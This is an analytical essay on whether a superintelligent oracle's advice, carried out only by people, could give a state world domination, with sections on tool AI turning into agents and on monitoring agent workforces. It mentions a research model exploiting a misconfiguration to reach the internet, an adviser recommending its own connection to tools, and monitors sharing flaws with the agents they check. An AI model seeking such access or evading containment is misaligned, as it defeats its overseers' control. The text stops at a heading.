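# Can Superhuman Advice Alone Give a Decisive Strategic Advantage?

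## The question and its terms

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea began as a safety proposal, since a machine that only answers questions looks easier to contain than one that acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the idea in a blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, and described it as a suggestion that kept coming back. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties with them. It also describes a danger from the oracle's owners, since the first group with a superintelligent oracle would have "immense power at their disposal".

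The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three, returned to the point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote on page 148 that an oracle that works exactly as intended can still be misused, because it could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. He treated this as obvious and did not explain there how an operator would use good answers to achieve domination.

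An oracle cannot drive a tank or sign a treaty. If a state, company or political faction owns one, its own people must carry out the oracle's recommendations while its rivals' people try to stop them. Could the owner still come to dominate all its rivals?

### Superintelligences, oracles and agents

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. Bostrom's preliminary definition, quoted by Wilks (2019) in a Gresham College lecture, describes intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains. Bostrom conceded that this was vague, but its breadth excludes calculators and chess engines, which outdo everyone at only one thing. He also treated speed, the joining of many minds, and quality of thought as separate attributes. Speed is probably worth the least to an owner who can use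 only advice. Getting an answer in a second instead of a week saves only a week, and people may then need a year to act on it.

Researchers dispute whether any one project could build such a system far ahead of the rest. Brundage (2015) collected some of the doubts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. The economist Robin Hanson thinks innovation is too widely spread for one project to pull far ahead of the world, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that growing complexity may block further progress by machines and humans alike. The question here is what the owner of such a system could do with its advice, assuming the system exists.

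Bostrom distinguished oracles from two other kinds of system, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and pursues long-range aims without waiting for anyone. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, arranged such systems along two axes, how far the system pursues goals and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, however, counts oracles as a subtype of genie. The more common term today is autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps in the world without a person approving each one. A sovereign is an autonomous agent, and so is a genie while it is carrying out a command.

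"Oracle" describes only a system's output. In a passage that Grace reprinted, Yudkowsky argued that a question-answerer needs goals, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and choose one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. A system could be as goal-directed internally as any agent and still count as an oracle, as long as it outputs only answers.

Bostrom held that the three kinds ultimately make the same things possible. An owner can ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions that achieve whatever a genie would have achieved, or even for the source code of a genie. He thought that cutting out the human intermediary would bring a small gain in speed and convenience, hardly worth the loss of the stronger containment that an oracle allows. A good deal of the claim about owners rests on that judgement, and Grace gave a reason to doubt it. She noted that if people must understand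 and approve every decision, things could get very slow, and even a modest slowdown might leave supervised systems unable to compete with freer ones. She was writing about oversight, but relying on people to carry out a plan delays it just as much as requiring their approval. If Grace is right, that delay may determine whether advice alone can give an owner a decisive advantage.

### How high the bar is

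An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if no rival or coalition of rivals could stop it or reverse what it has done. An adviser might help its owner win a war, an election or a market, but none of these is enough by itself. The defeated country may have allies who rearm, a party that wins an election faces another one, and a company that corners a market still answers to a government able to break it up.

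The topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage depends on circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. According to the page, domination may also be much harder to achieve than the power to threaten destruction, because it may require safety from present and future attack. A small nuclear-armed state, for example, can threaten to ruin its neighbours without governing any of them.

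Whether a country had a decisive advantage can be disputed even in hindsight. Bostrom suggested that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945, when it built the atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union did. One reader doubted this in the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the same notes. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and said that losing a few cities might only have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe.

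The example here is a mid-sized state with one per cent of world output, an ordinary army, a competent civil service and an adviser. The adviser is a superintelligent oracle whose answers serve its owner. The state is the advised actor, which receives the answers and can act on them only through people. No rival will have anything comparable for two years, which is a reasonable length for a lead. Bostrom put the gap between first and second at one to sixty months in six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads.

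The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, observed that new technologies usually spread widely before a small group can use them to win outright. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The state in the example starts with far more resources than that team, but the rest of the world still produces ninety-nine times as much as the state does. Even if output elsewhere didn't grow, the state would have to double its own about every three and a half months to catch up in two years.

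One reader replied that outproducing the world is the wrong test, because an actor that could defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than the world economy grows, would not need to produce nearly as much. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that rich would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to take other people's with impunity. A state is harder to seize than a firm, which is one reason the example uses a state. Sole possession of the AI also matters because, as Grace noted, copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if different parties controlled them.

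### The advice-only condition

Under the advice-only condition, the adviser answers in text, people read the answers, and people do everything else. The adviser has no network connection, machinery or bank account, and no other program acts on its output. Its information comes from what its owner's staff have loaded into it. An answer can be of any length or detail, so it may be a war plan, a chemical synthesis, a speech or ten thousand separate work orders. Labourers who follow those orders line by line are still people acting on advice, and their work is called AI-directed human labour. But if the owner's staff cannot read all of an answer before acting on it, the owner is no longer taking advice in the ordinary sense.

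An answer that is itself a program is hard to classify, because a machine starts acting once someone runs it. If the program does one fixed calculation, such as a timetable for supply trains, people still make the decisions, and it seems fair to treat the program like any other blueprint. If the program goes on to choose and take steps in the world, it is an autonomous agent. Using an oracle's answers to build an autonomous agent is conversion, and an owner who does that has left the advice-only condition, however little work it took. Many useful programs fall between these two cases, such as one that scans an enemy's networks and reports what it finds, and there is no sharp line dividing them.

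Advice-only use is no longer a technical necessity, because the leading AI systems of 2026 already act as agents, though none is a superintelligence. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants that can work on several of a user's computers, and a Meta agent that books tickets and tracks expenses. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Agents* describes tools that outside programmers can use to build their own agents. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a Google DeepMind robotics model has sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. Anyone who limits such a system to advice therefore does so by choice, perhaps from fear of losing control, and can lift the restriction or fail to enforce it. OpenAI made a similar choice when it barred internet access during the training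 of its most advanced models. According to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a research model had earlier exploited a misconfiguration to get limited access.

### What an advised actor needs

Six things have to go right for the state in the example. First, the adviser's answers must be useful, which its intelligence does not guarantee. Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that even the most capable AI will face limits on prediction and cannot replace strategic decision-making, partly because the data run out. He is writing about surprise in intelligence work, and his argument is strongest for questions such as what a rival's president will do in June. It is much weaker for requests such as a design for a quieter submarine. The staff must also ask the right questions, though they can ask the adviser which questions those are.

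The cabinet must then be willing to follow the advice. Bostrom pointed out that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. Strategic advice is seldom easy to check. If the adviser recommends scrapping half the navy, the cabinet can verify the recommendation only by scrapping the ships and waiting. An adviser that sees much further than its owner will also often recommend things that look odd.

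A willing organisation also needs execution capacity, which is how much of a plan its people can carry out correctly in a given time. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. An adviser might have replaced the physicists at Los Alamos, but people would still have had to pour the concrete. The marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more a state achieves when only the intelligence applied to a task rises, depends heavily on how much of the task is physical work.

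Besides its own people, the state needs the cooperation of suppliers, lenders, allies, and sometimes the population of the country it hopes to control. Readers of Grace's post argued over the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers overcame millions. One called this a clear case of decisive advantage. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, did not see the rebels as an objection, since an AI could find such helpers too, perhaps while serving as strategic adviser to one human faction. He may be right, but the state has to allow for helpers who refuse, demand something in return, or change sides.

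Recruiting people also makes surprise and secrecy harder. Bostrom expected that powerful states that saw superintelligence coming would target foreign projects through espionage, bribery, theft or attack. He thought an AI could nevertheless keep a lead, partly because its parts would be perfectly loyal, with no disgruntled employee for a competitor to buy off. He added that leaked secrets and the other usual troubles of human organisations would presumably continue to limit a project for as long as humans operated it. Humans run every part of an advised actor, so this part of the case for a decisive lead does not apply to it.

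The remaining requirement is speed, because rivals can respond without matching the adviser. They can form an alliance, cut off trade, copy what they see or strike first. The state spends its two years asking, reading, arguing, training and building. If the adviser designs a weapon in a day and the factory takes eighteen months to build it, the state has six months left to use it.

If the state had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the six needs, it would meet all of them about 26 per cent of the time. But the chances are surely not independent. The same adviser can help with the factory plan, the diplomacy and the cover story, which raises several chances together, and one well-placed defector could lower most of them. Some needs are also less strict than others, since a state that moves fast enough can still succeed if it loses its secrecy early.

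### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical arguments and mathematical and economic models address what better answers could achieve in principle, and how much of a plan survives when humans carry it out. Experimenters have given advice to game players, tested whether people follow recommendations they cannot check, and measured how well AI systems persuade. Field trials in real jobs and firms measure uplift, the improvement in people's results when they have AI help, and observers of deployed systems can compare advised people with autonomous agents. Detection statistics bear on secrecy, because a long run of improbable successes may reveal a hidden adviser. Researchers use war games and expert assessments to try to study the contest as a whole. All of this evidence is limited because nobody has observed a superintelligent adviser. The measurements come from weaker systems, or from strong ones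 in games with fixed rules, so applying any of them to the state in the example requires a further argument about what changes when the adviser is far better.

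## Arguments over what intelligence alone can achieve

Bostrom treated it as obvious that whoever had good answers could use them to achieve domination. Other writers have since supplied most of the missing argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Plans and inventions are the scarce input to power. Many states have soldiers, money and factories, and few come close to making the best use of them.
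2. An actor with good plans can hire, persuade or order people to carry them out.
3. An adviser can choose the plan that best fits the people available. If the army is slow and the ministers quarrel, it recommends something that a slow army and quarrelling ministers can manage.
4. Therefore the owner of a superintelligent adviser can achieve most of what the superintelligence could achieve by acting itself, including a decisive strategic advantage.

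An adviser that fits its plans to the people who must carry them out won't propose schemes they would botch. This answers the common complaint that humans are too clumsy to carry out a superintelligence's schemes. But it only guarantees the owner the best plan its people can manage, which may not be good enough. A perfect chess player with a lone king will lose to any competent opponent who has a king and queen. The argument therefore also needs the premise that at least one plan this state's people could carry out in two years ends in domination, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

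### Getting people to act

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Grace summarised them in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), and added that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom had in mind an AI acting for itself. An AI that only gives advice keeps some of these powers almost intact but can use others only through its owner's staff.

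| Power | What Bostrom's AI would use it for | What remains under the advice-only condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Nearly all of it, since a strategy is already a text |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Designs and test plans, while people run the tests and build the product |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | Scripts and speeches that people deliver |
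| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure | Instructions that staff follow at human speed |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Better management of the workforce the owner already has |
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Designs for a better system, which people must build |

Readers of Grace's notes argued over how far one such power could go, using the example of an AI that could only trade shares. One feared that it would make trillions for its owners. Another replied that the world would close its electronic markets rather than tolerate that much dominance, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person. This reply applies to any power that depends on other people continuing to deal with its owner, but not to a weapon, because the target of an attack cannot opt out.

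In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a mind without a body can get people to act for it. He considers the objection that lions would tear apart a lone human with no materials for making tools, and answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with. He offers two people as lower bounds on what it might do. Hitler used oratory and a grasp of his listeners' prejudices to take over a continent. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, became a multibillionaire after posting a design for the currency on a cryptography forum.

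Nakamoto is the better example of pure advice, since strangers read a text and put it into practice without anyone ordering them to. But they did so because they found the currency useful, and a plan for dominating the world offers much less to most of the people whose help it needs. Hitler's career shows that persuasion can win a government and an army, but a coalition then took back everything he had conquered, so he never had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Alexander was also asking whether to fear the AI itself. He set aside the case of an enemy government that asks an AI for superweapons because he thought the problem there would be the government.

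Kokotajlo draws most heavily on the historical evidence. He cites the campaigns of Afonso de Albuquerque as well as the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that an actor can sometimes take over large regions without having more power than everyone else combined. He credits the conquerors' technology, but also their skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left.

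Some people attribute the conquests to disease. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Aztecs and Incas would have been far stronger on paper than the invaders even after losing 90 per cent of their strength. This may understate the damage, because a society that loses most of its people can also lose its chain of command. Afonso's case does not have this problem, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since he took ports and sea routes without overthrowing the great states of Asia.

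Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' skill came from experience. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century sailing round Africa, taking ports and building forts. An adviser could know every account of those campaigns, but the officers acting on its advice would be attempting conquest for the first time. It is unclear how far the adviser's intelligence could make up for their lack of practice.

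Kokotajlo is much more cautious about how far AI could persuade whole populations. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which he presents as speculation, he considers AI systems that help people persuade others. He expects such tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving societies reasoning somewhat worse than before. In the example, the state's rivals would have no defence as good as its adviser for two years, so his forecast may be too mild for this case.

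### Culture, cooperation and brains

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the mistake he sees in such arguments "thinkism", the belief that enough thinking can solve a problem without the slow work of experiment. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the underlying premise that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis, in a review that Grace quoted, replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had brought no such power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are surely much cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

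Bostrom credited humans' success partly to their ability to pass on culture. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* saw no reason to think general intelligence was the key to that ability, which might instead have come from improvements specific to storing and communicating information. Another reader noted that human capabilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years, which no change in intelligence can explain. A third objected that people with stone tools had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. These facts can both be true if intelligence allowed humans to start accumulating culture, and culture then produced most of the later growth in their capabilities.

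The AI researcher François Chollet makes the related argument that intelligence depends on its situation. A mind works through a body, in surroundings that limit what it can do, and relies on tools and knowledge that others have built up. This is a serious objection to the idea that a lone machine could outwit civilisation. It is weaker against a state with an adviser, because the state already has schools, laboratories, firms and a language for giving orders. But if power comes mainly from many people cooperating, the rest of the world has far more of it than a state with one per cent of world output. The adviser would have to make the state's people many times more effective, or win over a great many people elsewhere.

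Another dispute is whether "intelligence" is one thing that a system can have more of. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to combining search, pattern-matching and many other mechanisms into a single variable and then extrapolating it. The definition of superintelligence used here avoids part of this objection because it requires the system to outdo the best humans in nearly every field, but it doesn't specify by how much. Outdoing them is worth little in a field where they already get most of what the information allows.

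### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used an idea from economics to argue that the marginal return to intelligence depends on whether something else is limiting the task. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so one that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei rejected both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He named five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves.

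One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. A third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some things impossible for anyone to predict, as in chaotic systems. Humans also impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their effect. Finally, physical laws are absolute, so no adviser will find a way to send a signal faster than light.

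These limits matter much more for some of the state's projects than for others. A better tax code or negotiating position needs little besides thought and a government willing to adopt it, while a new submarine also needs steel, trials and a trained crew. The human constraints also change when the AI's owner wants to dominate its rivals. Amodei was describing an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people. A ruthless government can skip the safety trials, but it still has to get work out of engineers who may be frightened, reluctant or secretly hostile.

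Amodei's best evidence that intelligence is sometimes the scarce input comes from biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and notes that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. He also thinks the AI wouldn't need a body to make them, because it could control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. If weapons research contains many overlooked ideas of this kind, an adviser could be enormously valuable to the state.

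Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that a discovery takes time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Competitors can use such an interval to make similar discoveries. Wu adds that they need only enough technology to block the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the means to dominate.

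Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around many of these limits by inventing faster experiments or building instruments to collect missing data. But his forecasts cover the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, and the state in the example has two years. His powerful AI also has far more freedom than an oracle. It uses the internet, works for weeks without supervision and runs as millions of copies. He wrote that a large group of very smart people would speed up progress, especially if they were not limited to analysis, but an adviser can only provide analysis.

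*Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but a superintelligence might be much cleverer than that. One reader on the discussion site LessWrong complained that Amodei gave no argument for AI progress stopping near the level of the best humans. In a footnote raised in the same discussion, he expects AI to go on improving but to achieve less with each improvement, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". That may be right, but he offers it as an assumption, and anyone who thinks a much better mind would quickly find ways around the five limits will reject it.

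### The virtual Bismarck

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei lists strategic advice as one of four AI tools that could be used to seize or entrench power, alongside fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and AI propaganda. A country, group or individual could consult what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany through diplomacy and three wars. He expects this adviser to get the most out of the other three tools and probably to devise strategies he has not thought of.

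Much of this fits Amodei's earlier framework. He says that AI would probably make diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy substantially more effective, which is a claim about improving what a state already has. The real Bismarck had the Prussian army and still never came close to ruling Europe. Amodei also thinks the need for human cooperation limits power. Today's autocracies depend on humans to carry out their orders, he writes, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons and strategic AI is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A state with AI advice but no autonomous agents would still need that cooperation.

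Another passage is harder to reconcile with the five limits. If one country's military owned a "country of geniuses" and no other country had an equivalent, Amodei finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves. He writes that they would be "outsmarted at every turn", as in a war between humans and mice. But humans are also thousands of times heavier than mice and have traps and poison, and even with these advantages they haven't eradicated mice. The comparison therefore overstates what intelligence alone contributes.

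Amodei answers the objection that an AI has no body by saying that many people already act on behalf of someone they have never met. Every large company depends on this, which is good evidence that an owner can get plans carried out, but it does not show that rivals would be unable to stop them. Amodei disagrees with Wu about whether rivals could, because he thinks countermeasures such as defensive drones and better cyberdefence would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them. He is probably right about contests between machines, where the better software may win in seconds. Wu's view better fits contests over factories, territory and allies, which are the kind an advised state would mostly face.

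### Necessary steps and alternative routes

The two sides disagree partly because they combine probabilities differently. Sceptics tend to take one plan, list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the state hopes to win with a new weapon. The cabinet must accept the advice, the plan must stay secret, the design must work, the factory must deliver on time, and rivals must fail to find a counter. If each step has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the plan has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵).

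Proponents argue that having many possible routes to a decisive advantage makes success more likely. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that catastrophic scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several would be enough, so refuting one does not refute the others. If the state has six independent routes, such as a weapon, a grand alliance or control of some vital industry, and each has a 17 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six fail is about 0.83⁶, or 33 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 67 per cent.

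The two sides can therefore agree that each step has a 70 per cent chance of success and still reach opposite conclusions. The larger figure depends on the routes failing independently, which is unlikely. Every route requires the cabinet to trust the adviser, and one defector could ruin all six. If *k* of the five steps are common to every route, failure at any of them defeats the whole effort, and the chance of success is 0.7ᵏ × [1 − (1 − 0.7⁵⁻ᵏ)⁶].

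| Steps common to all six routes | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 17% |

If the routes share all five steps, having six routes is no better than having one. For the state in the example, two or three shared steps seems a reasonable guess, since trust and secrecy matter on every route and a hostile coalition could block most of them. That would put its chances between about a third and a little under a half, though the 70 per cent figure is invented and a different one would change every row.

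Correlation among the steps of a single route has the opposite effect. If all five steps of the weapon plan always succeed or fail together, the chance of completing it rises from 17 per cent to 70. The sceptics also assume a fixed plan when they multiply the probabilities, but an adviser can suggest a repair when something goes wrong. One independent second attempt at each step would raise that step's chance of success to 91 per cent and the chance of completing all five to about 62 per cent. However, some steps, especially secrecy, allow no second attempt, and retrying the others uses up part of the two years.

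The proponents' calculation assumes that the state can try all six routes. A mid-sized state with one civil service can't pursue six at once. If it can carry out only two, its chance of success falls from 67 per cent to 31 per cent, even when the routes are fully independent. A failure on the first would also put its rivals on guard against the second.

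## Asking the adviser to design an autonomous agent

A mid-sized state with one civil service can carry out only a few plans at once. The cabinet could ease this staff shortage by asking the adviser how to build an AI that acts by itself. Once engineers built it, the state would have workers that it doesn't have to recruit, train or persuade, and would no longer be limited to advice that people must carry out.

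This argument rests on Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* (p. 150) that each type of system could more or less emulate the others. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace described this as a claim about long-run capabilities, which are mostly the same because people can use one type of system to make another. But the long run may be longer than two years, and Bostrom's point doesn't establish how long it would take to make one type from another.

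Conversion also needs an oracle with broad knowledge, which the adviser in the example has. Arbital mentions a hypothetical oracle that could output only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and nobody could get an agent's design from that.

The adviser might suggest an autonomous agent even if its owner doesn't ask for one. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that came out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, supposes that someone asks an AI for the best plan within its controller's resources. Those resources include money, energy and social power, but also the AI itself, which may be the most useful. A cabinet that asks only how to win a trade war could therefore be told to connect the adviser to the internet. The adviser could recommend this without any desire for freedom, because it might be the best answer to the question.

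### The debate over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A discussion post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the passage. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could run as a tool, and would be extraordinarily useful and far safer that way.

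In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that such a system would be much harder to make safe than it sounded. Like an agent, it would need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and an understanding of what its user wanted. He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought programmers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

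Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about safety, but both of their accounts imply that turning a tool into an agent would be fairly easy. If the two steps are separable, as Karnofsky claimed, a programmer can do it by replacing the second step. If tools and agents are much alike inside, as Yudkowsky claimed, anyone who has built an adviser has already done most of the work of building an agent. One commenter on the critique noted that Karnofsky himself had said the conversion would be relatively easy.

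An autonomous agent can easily replace the people who carry out the advice only when a computer can perform the action. A program can place a share order because the exchange's computers will accept it, but it can't build a submarine by itself. An adviser converted into an agent could write code, trade, negotiate by email and attack networks without waiting for staff. The state would still need people or robots for physical work, so the conversion would relieve only part of its shortage of workers.

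Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer is reasonable if the danger is a rogue programmer, but it helps less if a state owns the adviser, because the people who want to turn the adviser into an agent may also control its security.

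### Why owners would want an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition pushes users from tools to agents, partly because agents are faster. If the person overseeing a share-trading program causes half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. An owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

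Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiments to run. He offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose not to act, so being able to act doesn't make it do worse, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

This proof compares the best agent with the best tool, but the cabinet faces a different choice. The state already has a superintelligent adviser, and a new agent it could build within two years might be much less intelligent. Unless the state lets the adviser itself act, it may have to choose between excellent advice that people carry out slowly and worse decisions that a machine carries out immediately.

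During its two-year lead, the state is also under less competitive pressure than Gwern's traders and armies. Its main worry is the lead running out. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

The history of language models largely supports him. A language model takes in text and outputs more text. Programmers turn one into an agent by writing software that looks for commands in the output, such as to run a program or search a database. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model indicates that the task is complete. The essay *The Hopium Wars* describes today's most capable AI systems as hybrids of language models and long-term memory, code compilers,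 databases and other tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that companies build agents because their users want them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company's change from AI that suggests code to AI that also runs it. Between 2023 and 2025, people copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors. Later versions of Claude, the company's AI model, wrote whole files and then ran the code themselves. The amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code. The models were also getting better, so the change from advice to action can't explain the whole increase.

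### What people would still have to do

The quickest form of conversion is to put the adviser into a software loop of this kind. The state could instead give the adviser's instructions to an ordinary coding agent, which would also end the advice-only condition. A more cautious cabinet might train a new, narrower system to the adviser's design, to avoid giving a superintelligence free access to the state's computers. The table gives guesses of how many months the first and third options might take. The guesses already account for the adviser's help and assume that the steps are done one after another.

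| Step | Connecting the adviser to tools | Training a new system | What advice can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | 0 | 10 | The number of chips needed, but hardly their delivery |
| Assemble or train the system | 1 | 4 | Programming and the number of failed attempts |
| Test it | 3 | 6 | Writing tests and finding faults |
| Decide to trust it | 4 | 2 | Explaining the design, as far as people can follow it |
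| Total | 8 | 22 | |

On these guesses, the state would have sixteen months to use its agent if it connected the adviser, and two months if it trained a new system.

A state that runs the adviser already has some computing power, but it would need far more to run a large workforce of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Advice can do little to speed up the work of chip factories or power companies, and Anthropic names chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion as possible limits on AI progress. A big order for chips might also alert the state's rivals.

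The adviser could help more by reducing the hardware needed. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. A speed-up close to 52 times in a full-sized training run might mean the state doesn't need most of the new chips, but engineers have probably already removed much of the waste from those runs. Claude also found its improvements by repeatedly running and timing its code, whereas an adviser would have to wait for staff to run each version and report back.

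Most of the time in training is spent running the machines. Good advice could prevent failed attempts, though perhaps not all of them, because a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models. A superintelligence might foresee such failures, but the state couldn't be sure that it had until the full-sized system was running.

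Testing is slow partly because people learn what an agent will do by letting it do things. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described turning question-answerers into tools and then into agents as a natural progression in his work. It took him long experience and many errors to learn to make agents that didn't wreck things, and they still surprised him. The state could follow his example and give its agent small jobs first, but each month spent doing so would shorten its lead.

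People can't watch everything that a large number of agents do. Mint reported that an automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people. The adviser could design similar monitors for the state, but if it had also designed the agent, one hidden flaw in its reasoning might affect both the agent and the monitors.

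The cabinet must still decide whether to trust the agent, and I expect that decision would take longer than any of the programming. Yudkowsky gives the example of an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when its users can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The design of a new kind of AI may be just as hard to check. People often follow advice they can't verify, but a cabinet can stop halfway through a strange plan, whereas an agent may finish before anyone notices a mistake. If the cabinet isolated the adviser because it doubted the adviser's motives, connecting the adviser to tools would remove that protection.

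### How much of AI research AI already does

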